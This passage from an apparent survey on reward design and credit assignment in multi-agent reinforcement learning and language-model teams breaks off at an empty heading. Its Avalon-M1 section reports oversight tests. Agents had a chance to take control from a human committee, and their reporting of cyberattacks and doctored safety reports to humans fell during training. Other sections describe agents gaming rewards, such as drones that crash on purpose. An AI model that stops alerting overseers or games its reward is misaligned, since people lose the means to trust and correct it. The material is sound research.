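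Gradual switching has a clearer advantage against forgetting, because the individual reward keeps reinforcing basic skills while the agents learn from the shared one. Berner and colleagues saw a similar problem with abrupt changes to the game rather than the reward. Dota 2 lets players pay to revive a dead hero immediately, and at first a fixed script made this decision for OpenAI Five. When the researchers gave the agents full control of the decision in one step, the agents made it badly, the whole team adapted its strategy to those mistakes, and its skill dropped. The researchers therefore introduced such changes in a small share of games and slowly increased the share. If skill fell, they went back and increased it more slowly.

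The agents also need to keep exploring after the switch. In Rerun, a bonus for varied actions stayed at its initial level until day 33, almost three weeks after team spirit began to increase. However, more exploration by each agent separately does little for the hare hunters. If each hunts stag in 2% of rounds, both do so together in only 1 round in 2,500. Even if each tried stag more often, most attempts would still fail because the other agent was hunting hare, so they need to try it at the same time.

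The order in which agents meet parts of a task can also matter. OpenAI's researchers added Divine Rapier, a powerful item, to the original run only after team spirit (τ) had reached 1. When a hero carrying it dies, it drops and anyone can pick it up. Rerun's agents had access to it from the beginning, and their skill declined as they started using it. In a repeat without the item, they continued to improve. Berner and colleagues suspect that lower team spirit caused the decline, because such a valuable item can make rewards vary too much to predict reliably, but they did not test this separately.

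### Training subordinate agents before their coordinator

Some two-level systems train different agents in the local and global phases. The subordinate agents learn their tasks first, and a coordinator then learns to direct them. The subordin agents' reward need not change between phases.

*Learning Multi-Agent Coordination for Enhancing Target Coverage in Directional Sensor Networks* (Xu, Zhong and Wang, 2020) trains on individual rewards first and a shared reward second, for sensors, such as cameras, that turn to follow moving targets. Every ten steps, a coordinator assigns targets to each sensor. A sensor's individual reward depends on how directly it points at its assigned targets, while the coordinator's reward is the share of all targets that at least one sensor covers.

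Xu and colleagues explain that each level would be harder to train if both were trained at once. Untrained sensors would cover targets poorly even with good assignments, and an untrained coordinator would give sensors pointless assignments, such as following two targets that are far apart. The researchers therefore trained the sensors first, assigning each one whatever targets were in range.

With four sensors and five targets, the system covered 72% of targets on average. A conventional optimisation method covered 54%, and the best of three other multi-agent learning methods covered 46%. The researchers tested versions without some parts of the coordinator's network, but not a version with both levels trained together, so it is unclear how much the training order contributed.

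Xu and colleagues trained the coordinator with a simple script in place of the learned sensors, because the simulation ran at 75 frames per second with the script and 25 with the learned sensors. The script could read information from the simulator that real sensors would not have. They brought the learned sensors back for testing, and the good result suggests that a coordinator can work with subordinates it has never trained with, as long as they carry out its instructions in much the same way.

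Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a more general version. Subordinate agents first learn a range of distinct behaviours, each triggered by a particular signal. The trainer then freezes their policies and uses the team reward to train a coordinator that chooses the signals. Because the agents' responses to each signal stay fixed, the coordinator does not have to keep adjusting to them. Kimi K2.5, a language-model system, also trains its coordinator with frozen subagents.

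A small example in the paper shows the value of a coordinator. Four agents each choose one of four lanes, and each earns 1 if it has the lane to itself or loses 1 if it shares. Identical agents choosing at random average a total of −0.625, while a coordinator that assigns each agent its own lane raises the total to 4. In a longer version, the correct assignment changes every 25 steps, so the coordinator has to issue new signals at least that often.

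The example assumes the agents can already follow the signals, so it does not test whether training them first is better. Lee and colleagues also allow for training both levels together, which they say may be better when the designer does not know in advance how to divide the work into skills.

A coordinator could solve the stag hunt by telling both agents to hunt stag in the same round. This works only if the frozen agents learned in the first phase to hunt either animal on request. The first phase should therefore reward agents for following a wide range of instructions, including some that are not in their immediate interest.

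### Local and group rewards in every update

Eckel and Meeß (2026), in *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train on individual rewards before group rewards within each update. Their method, HLC, gives every agent a local critic that predicts its individual return and at least one "lead critic" that predicts the return of a group. Lead critics only evaluate the agents' actions during training and do not direct them.

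An update works as follows:

1. The local critic adjusts the agent's policy.
2. The agent chooses a new action with the adjusted policy.
3. The lead critic evaluates this action and adjusts the policy again.
4. The trainer moves on to the next agent, in random order.

Each agent's update ends with the group's reward, so the next agent learns alongside more cooperative teammates. Because the cycle repeats throughout training, the agents never train for long on individual rewards alone, but those rewards keep reinforcing their basic skills.

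Eckel and Meeß tested HLC on simulated drones that escort or observe a moving target. HLC did better than a method with only local critics and one with only a central critic. On a standard navigation task where most of the reward was already shared, it performed about as well as the central-critic method.

One version of the escort task shows how an individual reward can guard against a flaw in a shared one. A drone that crashes loses 320 points and ends the episode for all eight. Spread over the team, the penalty is only 40 points each, which can be less than the drones would lose by flying badly for a whole episode. Drones trained with only a central critic learned to crash almost immediately. HLC's drones did not, because each also learned from its own reward, with the full 320-point penalty.

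The researchers also tried averaging the two critics' gradients into a single update. This version learned more slowly and less consistently than HLC, and its final performance was clearly lower on the observation task. It still beat both methods that use only one kind of critic, so much of HLC's advantage comes from using both rewards. HLC's faster learning may also be partly because it takes two steps for each one the averaged version takes. The comparison with averaging does not show that updating on local rewards first is better than updating on group rewards first.

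### An experiment that would isolate the order

Testing whether the order of the rewards matters requires five training runs with equal compute: individual reward only, shared reward only, a fixed mix of the two, individual then shared, and shared then individual. Each comparison between the individual-then-shared run and one of the others tests a different hypothesis.

| Compared with | Question |
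|---|---|
| Shared only | Does starting with individual rewards help? |
| Individual only | Does the shared phase add anything? |
| Fixed mix | Is it better to separate the rewards than to combine them? |
| Shared, then individual | Does the order matter, or only the use of both rewards? |

All five should use the same agents, environment, network and starting weights. Otherwise, a simpler first stage, like the one in CM3, could explain the result. If the two phases are equally long, the fixed mix should include one version with α = 0.5, so that both rewards have the same overall weight, and another with the best α found by search. The designer should judge every run by the global objective and repeat each run many times, because small early differences can decide whether agents end up hunting stag or hare.

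Reversing the order also changes which reward the agents learn from last. A sixth run could separate these effects by training on the shared reward, then the individual reward, then the shared reward again. If this run did better than training on the individual reward and then the shared one, with the same total time on each reward, the early shared phase would have helped the agents avoid bad habits. The tasks should include some in which one agent can improve the result alone and some in which several must change together, because the two small games lead to opposite predictions.

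None of the studies covered here tested all five reward schemes. Wang and colleagues came closest, testing individual rewards only, the team reward only, a sum of the two, and individual rewards followed by the team reward. They did not test the reverse order, which would be fairly easy to add because their code is public and most of their tasks are small simulations.

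## Different rewards for the coordinator and its subordinates

Mixed rewards and two-phase training both push every agent towards one common score. A two-level system can instead reward the coordinator for the global result and each subordinate for how well it follows the coordinator's directions. The Market agent, for example, would earn its reward by bringing cars to the crossing the coordinator named, whatever happened to them afterwards in Riverside.

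A subordinate then doesn't have to detect its own small effect on the whole city's delay, but the network depends heavily on the quality of the coordinator's directions.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

The idea dates from 1992, when Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* described a chain of managers modelled on a feudal estate. Each manager sets tasks for the level below and rewards or punishes it for the outcome, under two rules.

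Under reward hiding, a manager rewards a subordinate for completing its assigned task, even if the task turns out to be useless. A subordinate that fails the task gets no reward, even if its actions achieved the manager's own goal. Lower levels can therefore become skilled before the upper levels have learned which tasks to assign.

Information hiding means that each level observes only what it needs for its own choices. A subordinate doesn't have access to the task its manager received from above, and higher levels don't observe how lower levels carry out the orders they receive. This keeps each level's learning problem small.

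Dayan and Hinton tested the design on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a hidden goal. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, with a manager for every area. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search within the current area. Only one manager at each level was active at a time, so the experiment split up one agent's decisions rather than coordinating a team.

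A manager updated its estimates only when all the levels below it had followed their orders. Otherwise, it could credit an order with a success that came from lower levels ignoring that order.

The feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because it wasted many moves on impossible or misplaced orders, but it later learned much faster. The same happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, since the lower levels already knew their way around the maze. The researchers had done little to tune the learning settings, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The system also made some wrong moves after training. At one square it went north although south was better, which they attribute to how they had divided the maze.

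When several levels train at once, each may keep adjusting to the others and never settle. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a proof by Diogo Carvalho, Francisco Melo and Pedro Santos that Q-learning converges to the correct solution at every level of a feudal hierarchy. As the lower level's behavior converges, so does the upper level's environment. But the proof concerns the problem as divided between the levels, so it doesn't rule out losses from a poor division, like the wrong turn in the maze.

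### Several subordinates at once

*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) extended the design to subordinates that act at the same time. In its main test, a "speaker" sees which coloured landmark a "listener" should reach, but cannot move. The listener can move and see the landmarks, but doesn't know which one is the target. Normally both agents receive the same reward, which is higher the closer the listener is to the target.

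In Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies (FMH), the speaker is the coordinator and keeps this reward. The speaker names a landmark in each message, and the listener's reward depends on its distance from that landmark, even if the real target is a different one.

Ahilan and Dayan compared FMH with two methods that use the shared reward. DDPG trains each agent separately, as FMH does, while MADDPG gives each agent a critic that sees everyone's observations and actions during training. The table shows the average reward per episode at the end of 100,000 training episodes, and scores closer to zero are better. The last column is for a policy that heads for the middle of the landmarks.

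| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

MADDPG matched FMH on the smallest task but did much worse as the number of landmarks or listeners grew. With ten listeners, both shared-reward methods did worse than simply moving to the middle. Some of this poor performance is expected from the variance argument, because each listener's shared reward depends mostly on the other nine. Rewarding each listener individually for reaching its true target might therefore have closed much of the gap, without any rule that listeners obey the coordinator.

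FMH had other advantages. Its designers fixed the meaning of each message, whereas agents with a shared reward had to develop their own code. FMH's listeners trained for 10,000 episodes before the speaker began to learn, and the speaker had to keep each message for eight of an episode's 25 steps.

With one listener and 12 landmarks, FMH still beat both other methods without the early training. Holding each message fixed for several steps mattered more. When the speaker could change its message at every step, FMH did only about as well as MADDPG. Holding messages fixed did not help MADDPG, so the gain seems to have required both the obedience reward and steady instructions. A listener can earn little by following an order that changes before the listener can carry it out.

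In a second task, three listeners had to cover three targets among six landmarks, and only the speaker could tell targets from decoys. FMH's listeners covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG's, and agents trained with the other two methods collided more than four times as often. Only the listeners' rewards included a penalty for collisions, so each listener had to avoid collisions while following the coordinator's orders. In a version where one listener was faster than the others, the coordinator always sent it to the farthest target. A coordinator can therefore learn from results alone what its subordinates do well.

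### When obedience serves the network

Write m for the coordinator's directions, a(m) for what the subordinates do in response, and G for the global objective. The coordinator's training looks for the m that maximises

G(a(m))

If some set of directions describes the best joint plan, and the subordinates always follow m, the best result the coordinator can achieve is also the best result for the network. The subordinates never need to know G. The coordinator can also change several agents' actions at once, so it could move the two road crews off their poor plan.

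The speaker-and-listener task fits these conditions unusually well because there is a message for every landmark, the speaker knows the target, and the listener has no other information about it. A city fits them less well because the coordinator's options may not include a good route, in which case obedient subordinates will follow a bad one.

A subordinate may also know something the coordinator doesn't. Suppose Market can send cars to an east or a west crossing, and the east one usually saves the city 5 minutes. On one morning in ten, a crash that only the Market agent can see makes the east crossing 40 minutes slower than the west. The coordinator can't tell which mornings have a crash, so it should always order east, which saves 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 40 = 0.5 minutes on average. If Market switched to the west crossing on crash mornings, the average saving would be 4.5 minutes, but rewarding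 it only for obedience teaches it to send cars east even then.

One remedy is to reward Market for the city's result and add a bonus for obeying. If the bonus is worth less than 40 minutes, Market gains by disobeying on crash mornings but not on ordinary ones. Dayan and Hinton also note that a subordinate could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it knew the manager's task, but that giving every level full information would restore the large learning problem that the hierarchy was meant to divide.

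The measure of a subordinate's obedience can also be wrong. Suppose the coordinator asks Market to reduce traffic at the Riverside crossing, and a sensor there counts cars. Market could lower the count by holding cars just short of the sensor, much as the merging car in the ramp experiment raised average speed by standing still.

Finally, the coordinator may set goals that the subordinate can't reach. When such a goal fails, the coordinator can't tell whether the goal was bad or the subordinate was not yet skilled enough. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, therefore include the subordinate's success in the coordinator's objective:

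η_coordinator + λ · η_subordinate

Here η_coordinator is the expected return on the real task, η_subordinate is the subordinate's expected return for reaching its goals, and λ is a small weight. The trainer calculates how a slight change in the goal would affect the subordinate's return and uses this to adjust the coordinator. This gives the coordinator direct information about which goals the subordinate can reach.

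Kreidieh and colleagues compared their method, CHER, with the same hierarchy without the extra term. When a simulated walking robot had to collect apples and avoid bombs, the maximum return rose from 3.04 to 4.10. When a central policy controlled some of the cars on a single-lane highway, the return rose from 3,852 to 4,546. The controlled cars learned to leave gaps that kept stop-and-go waves from spreading, while the other methods did no better than human drivers alone.

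Kreidieh and colleagues got the best results with small weights, using values of λ from 0.005 to 0.02. In the apple task, they found that larger values slowed training or stopped it completely. They suggest that the added signal overwhelmed the coordinator's learning. The subordinate's return was not significantly higher with a large λ than with the best λ, which is evidence against the coordinator setting only easy goals. These experiments used one coordinator policy and one subordinate policy, so they don't show how the method would handle conflicts among several subordinates.

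### Rewarding subordinates with the coordinator's advantage

*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) presents HiMPo, a method that rewards subordinates without measuring obedience. A subordinate earns a positive reward when the result of a direction is better than the coordinator estimated. The directions are lists of numbers whose meaning the agents learn, so the designer doesn't have to define what following them would look like.

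In the two-level version, the coordinator sends each agent a new direction every K steps. Let R be the reward that the agent collects from the environment during those steps. Let V and V′ be the coordinator's estimates of future reward at the beginning and end of the interval, and γ the discount factor. The subordinate's reward for each step is

(R + γV′ − V) / K

The part in brackets is the coordinator's advantage. Suppose the coordinator expects a car to need another 40 minutes. Five steps later, 8 minutes have passed and it expects another 30. With γ = 1, the advantage is −8 − 30 + 40 = 2, so the subordinate receives 0.4 for each of the five steps.

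To see why this reward is aligned with the task, add up the advantages over a whole run, again with γ = 1:

(R₁ + V₁ − V₀) + (R₂ + V₂ − V₁) + … = R₁ + R₂ + … − V₀

The intermediate estimates cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping, and the estimate at the end of the run is zero. V₀ depends only on the starting situation and the coordinator's existing estimates, so the subordinate can't change it. The policy with the highest total advantage therefore also has the highest total reward from the environment.

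Marzi and colleagues prove such a result for each level of the hierarchy. The result for the lower levels requires discount factors close to 1 and short intervals between directions, because the levels count time differently. Suppose both levels use a discount factor of 0.99 and the coordinator acts every five steps. The subordinate discounts a reward 50 steps away 50 times, giving it a weight of 0.61, while the coordinator discounts it only 10 times, giving it a weight of 0.90.

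The proof also assumes that the other levels stay fixed while one level learns, although Marzi and colleagues train all levels at once. It treats the agents as identical, with the same kinds of observations, actions and rewards, which would poorly describe a port district and a residential one. The "global" objective in the theorem is the expected return of a typical agent, which represents the whole team only because the agents are identical. If the environment's rewards leave out part of what the designer wants, HiMPo passes that error down to every level.

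Marzi and colleagues tested HiMPo on a foraging task with ten agents. Agents get an immediate reward for eating food. Delivering it to a fixed place earns no immediate reward but gives everyone more time to forage. The table compares three rewards for the subordinates, all within the same hierarchy. The scores are average returns over eight runs.

| Subordinates' reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
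| Coordinator's advantage | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 |
| Coordinator's advantage plus own environment reward | 1,682 | 768 | 381 |
| Own environment reward only | 565 | 446 | 375 |

On the hard version, adding the agents' own rewards to the advantage cut the return by two thirds. The advantage and the environment reward favour nearly the same policy when the discount factor is close to 1, so the gap between the first and last rows probably comes from what the agents learn. They can easily discover the immediate reward for eating, but the benefit of delivering food arrives much later.

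The choice of reward mattered much less when robots had to explore an area and earned points as soon as they reached a valuable new spot. With seven robots, the three rewards led to scores of 121, 117 and 117. This task used a three-level hierarchy, whose middle level receives the top level's advantage plus the environment rewards of the individual robots. Without those individual rewards, the score fell to 67, so the middle level still needed a reward that showed which robot had done well.

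In StarCraft battles where every agent receives the same team reward, two standard versions of PPO without a hierarchy did better than HiMPo. Marzi and colleagues point out that under a shared reward, all the directions the coordinator sends at the same moment have the same return, so it gets no direct evidence of which one worked.

### Deliveries, power grids and traffic signals

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (Lei, Ma et al., 2026) combines a global reward with an obedience bonus in HRL4AG, a system that assigns orders to drones and ground vehicles. The coordinator chooses the type of vehicle for each order, and its subordinates then score the individual vehicles.

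In HRL4AG, the coordinator receives 1.5 points for matching an order with a vehicle, 3 for picking it up and 10 for delivering it, along with smaller adjustments. The subordinates receive the same reward, plus a bonus if they use the type of vehicle the coordinator preferred or a penalty if they don't. With 50 vehicles, HRL4AG delivered 39 orders in a simulation based on Shanghai data and 88 in one based on Chengdu data, while the best competing methods delivered 31 and 71.

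Deliveries fell when Lei and colleagues removed the bonus and trained both levels on the global reward alone. The researchers explain that subordinates then had trouble isolating their own contributions. The bonus must have helped by making the task easier to learn rather than by improving alignment, because a subordinate that receives the coordinator's exact reward is already fully aligned with it.

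A matched order earns 1.5 points even if it is never delivered, so ten failed matches earn 15 points, slightly more than the 14.5 for one completed delivery. Lei and colleagues add a term for the share of matched orders that vehicles pick up and deliver, which should discourage this. The obedience bonus has the same weakness because it depends on the match rather than the delivery.

de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025), in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, reverse the usual order of decisions. Grid operators can relieve an overloaded power line by changing the connections inside a substation. In this system, each regional agent proposes a change in its own region, and the coordinator picks one proposal. The coordinator can therefore use local knowledge before it decides, where a conventional coordinator would have to choose a region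 without knowing what its agent would do.

The reward reflects how far the lines across the grid are from their limits, but only the agent whose proposal the coordinator picked receives it. If the grid then needs no action for a while, the same agent also receives the rewards from that period. This is a simple form of credit assignment, since an unused proposal has no effect on the grid. But agents the coordinator rarely picks gain little experience, so the researchers delayed training until every agent had a minimum amount of data or any one agent had twice that amount.

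The table shows how many five-minute steps the best version of each system kept a simulated 14-node grid running, out of a possible 8,064.

| System | No outages | Random line outages |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,528 | 350 |
| Single trained agent | 6,744 | 517 |
| Trained regional agents, rule-based coordinator | 1,534 | – |
| Trained regional agents, trained coordinator | 7,511 | 1,122 |
| Untrained regional agents, trained coordinator | 7,854 | 924 |

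With a rule-based coordinator, the trained regional agents did little better than taking no action. A trained coordinator raised the result almost fivefold, with the same reward rule for the regional agents. In this system, good coordination mattered more than the reward rule alone.

The untrained regional agents in the last row receive no reward. They simulate every change available in their region one step ahead and propose the one that best relieves the most heavily loaded line. Their success shows that the hierarchy can work without rewarding regional agents, though the simulations take a lot of computation. de Mol and colleagues did not test rewarding every regional agent, so the value of rewarding only the selected one is unknown. The results with outages are also uncertain, because survival times varied widely and only two of ten training runs with untrained regional agents finished.

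Traffic-signal control often has the same two-level structure, and Marzi and colleagues list it among the areas where feudal methods have improved performance. FMA2C, for example, penalises workers for congestion and waiting, which gives them a reason to prevent long queues even if their manager overlooks those queues. Dividing the rewards between levels doesn't remove conflicts between managers, however, because each manager's reward covers only its own region. Two neighbouring managers could still push traffic onto each other.

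### Smaller decisions or better rewards

A hierarchy can improve results by giving each agent fewer options or by giving it a more useful reward. Comparing a complete two-level system with a single agent doesn't separate these effects, which is one limitation of CityNav's test without the hierarchy.

HRL4AG comes closer to isolating the effect of the bonus because it removes the bonus and the hierarchy separately. Comparing the full system with a two-level version that has no bonus measures the effect of the bonus, because the division of decisions stays the same. Comparing that two-level version with a single agent measures the effect of dividing the decisions, because both use only the global reward.

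Replacing the hierarchy with a single agent reduced deliveries and, in Shanghai, increased the total decision time for a run of up to 50 steps from 0.35 to 22.1 seconds. Choosing between drones and ground vehicles first rules out only about half the vehicles for each order, which seems too few to make decisions 63 times faster. The single agent may therefore have differed from the full system in other ways, so having more options may not be the only reason it made fewer deliveries.

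HiMPo's foraging test isolates the effect of the reward better, since the hierarchy, the directions and the coordinator's reward all stay the same. The power-grid results are better evidence about the effect of dividing the decision. A single agent must choose among 73 possible changes, while each regional agent considers only those in its own region and the coordinator considers one proposal from each. The system with untrained regional agents outlasted the single agent, so better rewards for subordinates can't explain its lead. Simulating the changes in advance probably explains part of the lead, because a single agent that simulated all 73 and chose the best one, without any training, survived 7,717 steps when there were no outages.

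FMH shows that the effects of reward and decision structure can depend on each other. The agents have the same possible actions under each method, but holding a message for eight steps reduces the speaker's choices from 25 per episode to 4. This reduction greatly helped agents with an obedience reward but did not help agents with a shared reward. Testing each change alone would have made both look unimportant, so a full comparison needs all four combinations of reward and decision structure.

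For CityNav, one intermediate design would be a two-level system in which both levels receive only the network score. Comparing it with a single agent given the same score and training would show the value of dividing the decision. Comparing it with a version that adds a bonus for following the coordinator would show the value of separate rewards. The bonus would have to reward following the coordinator's looser advice, such as which roads to avoid, because every path on a regional agent's list already keeps to the chosen sequence of regions. However, a regional agent is also most likely to have good reasons to disobey this looser advice.

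## Role rewards and team rewards in groups of language models

Several recent systems train language models to work in two-level teams on coding, research and travel planning. Some give every agent the same reward, some reward each role differently, and Kimi K2.5 trains only the coordinator. The agents in a team often share one set of weights, so an update meant for one role also changes the others.

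### One reward for a whole organisation

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as an organisation. One copy, the "CEO", plans the work and can hire up to eight specialists, which are copies with different instructions. The agents share files and write to each other on a message board.

The team's reward is the sum of the rewards its agents earn from the task. The trainer runs each task 16 times and compares the results, much as GRPO does. Every token that any agent wrote in an attempt then receives the same advantage, so a specialist that solved the problem gets no more credit than one that duplicated another agent's work. A penalty for using fewer specialists than the budget allows pushes the model to practise teamwork. A time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, makes working in parallel more valuable.

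If nine agents contributed equally and independently, each one's contribution would have a correlation of only a third with the team's score. Zarov and colleagues compensate for this weak correlation with large batches, using 200 groups of 16 attempts per update early in training and up to 900 groups later. They are unsure whether large batches alone would work for hundreds of agents.

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. That average covers four team sizes, including a single agent working alone, so the rise measures the effect of training rather than teamwork. The trained model scored 3.6 points higher on average with eight hires than alone. The largest gains came on work that agents can divide. The score rose from 21.4% to 37.0% on JobBench, a test of professional tasks, but fell from 48.3% to 41.6% on Terminal-Bench, a software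 test.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that a team can learn useful cooperation without an estimate of each agent's contribution. The results support this, but the researchers report no comparison with a version that assigns credit to each agent. A method such as COMA or COSAC might have learned faster or scored higher.

The agents also did more of the work that a purely individual reward might have discouraged. The share of organisations in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Specialists planned or offered to help a teammate in 10% of attempts at the start of training and in almost 60% near the end. How much these habits contributed to the higher scores is unknown.

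### Cooperation and oversight outside the training tasks

Training on a collective reward did not always make the model more cooperative. Zarov and colleagues had eight copies of the model play a stag hunt in which at least six had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed. During training, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%. The agents rarely became more selfish in their reasoning, but they more often cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff for not choosing stag.

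The researchers also tested whether agents would report serious problems to humans. They ran each of the three scenarios 30 times at each stage of training.

- In one scenario, agents could take control away from a human committee. None did in 300 runs. But every run at step 50 included a report to an independent inspector, and from step 100 onwards at most 7% of runs included a report to the inspector or a petition to the committee.
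- In another, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. They refused, but the share of runs with a report to the responsible humans fell from 77% at step 50 to zero from step 186.
- In the third, engineers faced pressure to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99% refused at every stage. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, recovered to 68% and ended at 53%. The overall change was not statistically significant.

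Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. Training a single agent on the same tasks would help identify it. If that agent's reporting fell just as much, the collective reward would probably not be the cause.

### A separate reward for each role

*STRONGER-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of agents, such as one that writes code and one that writes tests for it. In *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026), a coordinator divides a trip into days, and separate agents each plan one day. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a team to answer factual questions. A leader assigns searches, searchers write reports, and an answerer gives the final answer.

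All three combine a team result with something specific to the role.

| System | Agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| STRONGER-MAS | Coder | Share of official tests passed, plus a role reward: 0.1 if the code compiles, 0.1 if it runs, and 0.8 × the share of official tests passed |
| STRONGER-MAS | Tester | Share of official tests the coder passes, plus a role reward based mainly on whether a correct program passes the tester's own tests |
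| HiMAP-Travel | Coordinator | 0.8 × trip score + 0.2 × accuracy in reading the request − 0.1 × rounds of planning |
| HiMAP-Travel | Day planner | 0.7 × trip score + 0.3 × own score + 0.15 if it finds a problem early |
| MultiAgent-OPD | Leader | 0.9 if the team finds a correct answer + up to 0.1 for search activity |
| MultiAgent-OPD | Answerer | 1 for a correct answer |
| MultiAgent-OPD | Searcher | Agreement with a trained teacher |

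STRONGER-MAS gives the team and role rewards equal weight, without tuning. But the coding team probably learns almost entirely from role rewards. At each turn, an agent writes four candidates from the same starting point, and the trainer scores them, calculates their advantages and continues with the best one. The tester's candidates do not change the coder's program for that turn, so all four receive the same team reward, which cancels out when the trainer calculates advantages. A good test can help the coder on the next turn, but only the selected candidate is carried forward, so the comparison cannot include this benefit. The coder's team and role rewards measure nearly the same thing.

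Zhao and colleagues tested simpler rewards on teams that solve puzzles. They rewarded both agents for the team's success, and the only role reward they kept was for correctly formatted output. With an eight-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 96% to 93% on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and from 93% to 89% on finding a path through a grid, but stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku. Detailed role rewards therefore added little in these teams of two, where credit is relatively easy to assign. They did not repeat the test on coding or mathematics.

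Training the agents together mattered much more. In the path-finding task, two smaller models trained separately solved 16% of problems when combined, while a pair trained together solved 96%. Swapping the roles of the jointly trained agents reduced accuracy to 6%.

### Searchers that stopped searching

MultiAgent-OPD's searchers have a harder credit problem. A searcher may write a useful report that the leader ignores, or a useless one may do no harm because the answerer already knows the answer. Sun and colleagues therefore first train a simpler team of one searcher and one answerer, mainly on whether the answer is correct. They freeze that model and use it as a teacher for the searchers in the larger team. Each token a searcher writes receives the advantage

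0.01 × log( π_teacher(token) / π_student(token) )

where the two terms are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give the token in the same context. If the teacher gives it a probability of 40% and the student 20%, the advantage is about +0.007. The searcher gets this feedback for every token, even when all of the team's attempts at a question fail.

The next table gives the average accuracy, over seven sets of questions, for different ways of training the searchers within the same hierarchy. The untrained team scored 28.60%.

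| What the searchers learn from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained teacher | 38.68 |
| Prompted critic, final answer and search bonus | 34.62 |
| No direct training | 29.82 |
| Untrained model as teacher | 29.50 |
| Final answer only | 17.78 |

The trained teacher beat the prompted critic, a language model that judges each report, by 4.06 percentage points. Part of that lead may come from completing answers more reliably, because the critic's team gave no usable answer in 3.73% of cases. If the team had answered those cases correctly as often as the others, the gap would have shrunk to about 2.7 points.

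The searchers that learned only from final answers stopped using the search tool. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of runs without a search rose from 0.5% to 100%, although they kept writing reports. This version scored low partly because the researchers tested it at step 500, after its accuracy on a separate set of development questions had fallen from a peak of 30.9% at step 200 to 19.2%.

This collapse does not show that a team reward must fail, because a small bonus for searching might have prevented it without a teacher. The teacher also learned mainly from final answers, but a tenth of its searcher's reward was such a bonus. The searchers in the failed version had none, and Sun and colleagues did not test adding one.

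The difference in scale also makes Avalon-M1's success with one reward less surprising. Its model has 30 times as many parameters as MultiAgent-OPD's, and each update uses at least 3,200 attempts, compared with 160.

### Enforcing a shared limit instead of rewarding it

HiMAP-Travel's day planners share one budget, so an expensive first day can leave too little money for the rest of the trip. The coordinator suggests a budget for each day, but a separate program, the monitor, enforces the total by rejecting any booking that would exceed it. The monitor also rejects any booking that repeats a restaurant or attraction. If a planner declares its assignment impossible, the coordinator revises the plan.

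Bui and colleagues measured the share of trips that met every requirement on 180 validation requests.

| System | Valid trips (%) |
|---|---|
| Full HiMAP-Travel | 52.8 |
| Without the option to reject assignments | 48.9 |
| Without parallel planning | 45.6 |
| Without the monitor | 43.2 |
| Without the coordinator | 39.8 |
| DeepTravel, which plans the days in sequence | 45.6 |

Without the monitor, HiMAP-Travel did slightly worse than DeepTravel, so its advantage depends on a fixed rule as well as on its rewards. A comparable rule for a road network would cap the number of cars allowed into a district, which would limit some of the harm from selfish routing whatever the agents' rewards. These ablations remove parts of the system but no reward terms, so they do not show whether 0.7 and 0.3 are good weights for a day planner.

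A road network can also operate without a coordinator. In CoLLMLight, a system presented at ICLR 2026, a language model controls the signals at each intersection and takes conditions at neighbouring intersections into account. Its training uses feedback from a traffic simulator. Neighbouring agents can cooperate directly, but no agent is responsible for balancing traffic across the city.

### Whether a team score biases learning

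HieraMAS, another 2026 system, makes a stronger case against relying on the final reward, claiming that it gives biased gradients. An estimate is biased if its average over many attempts differs from the true value. For a team reward R, the standard policy-gradient result for agent i is

∇ᵢ E[R] = E[ R · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ) ]

The left side is the direction in which agent i's policy should change to raise the expected team reward. The right side is the average update that the team reward produces. The two sides are equal regardless of how many teammates the agent has or how capable those teammates are.

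Suppose the answerer is correct 90% of the time after a good report and 70% of the time after an empty one. The reward from a single attempt can easily be misleading, but good reports earn 0.2 more on average, which is exactly their benefit to the team. Proving that poor choices sometimes receive high rewards would therefore show that the reward is noisy, but not that it is biased, which would require the average update to point in the wrong direction.

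Zhao and colleagues make a similar claim about applying ordinary GRPO to conversations between agents. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, GRPO lowered their larger team's accuracy from 17.6% to 10.3%. They explain that GRPO compares agents in different situations, such as a coder who is given a nearly correct program and another who is given a broken one. This can give every answer in the bad situation a negative advantage. But, as with any baseline, this shift cancels out on average, so the mismatch mainly adds noise, though enough noise can still ruin a short training run.

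Some training choices introduce bias. STRONGER-MAS always continues from the best of four candidates, so later turns start from better work than the trained team will usually produce. Avalon-M1's trainer discards zero-reward attempts in some environments to discourage inaction, so the model gets no credit for doing nothing, even when that was the best choice.

### Training only the coordinator

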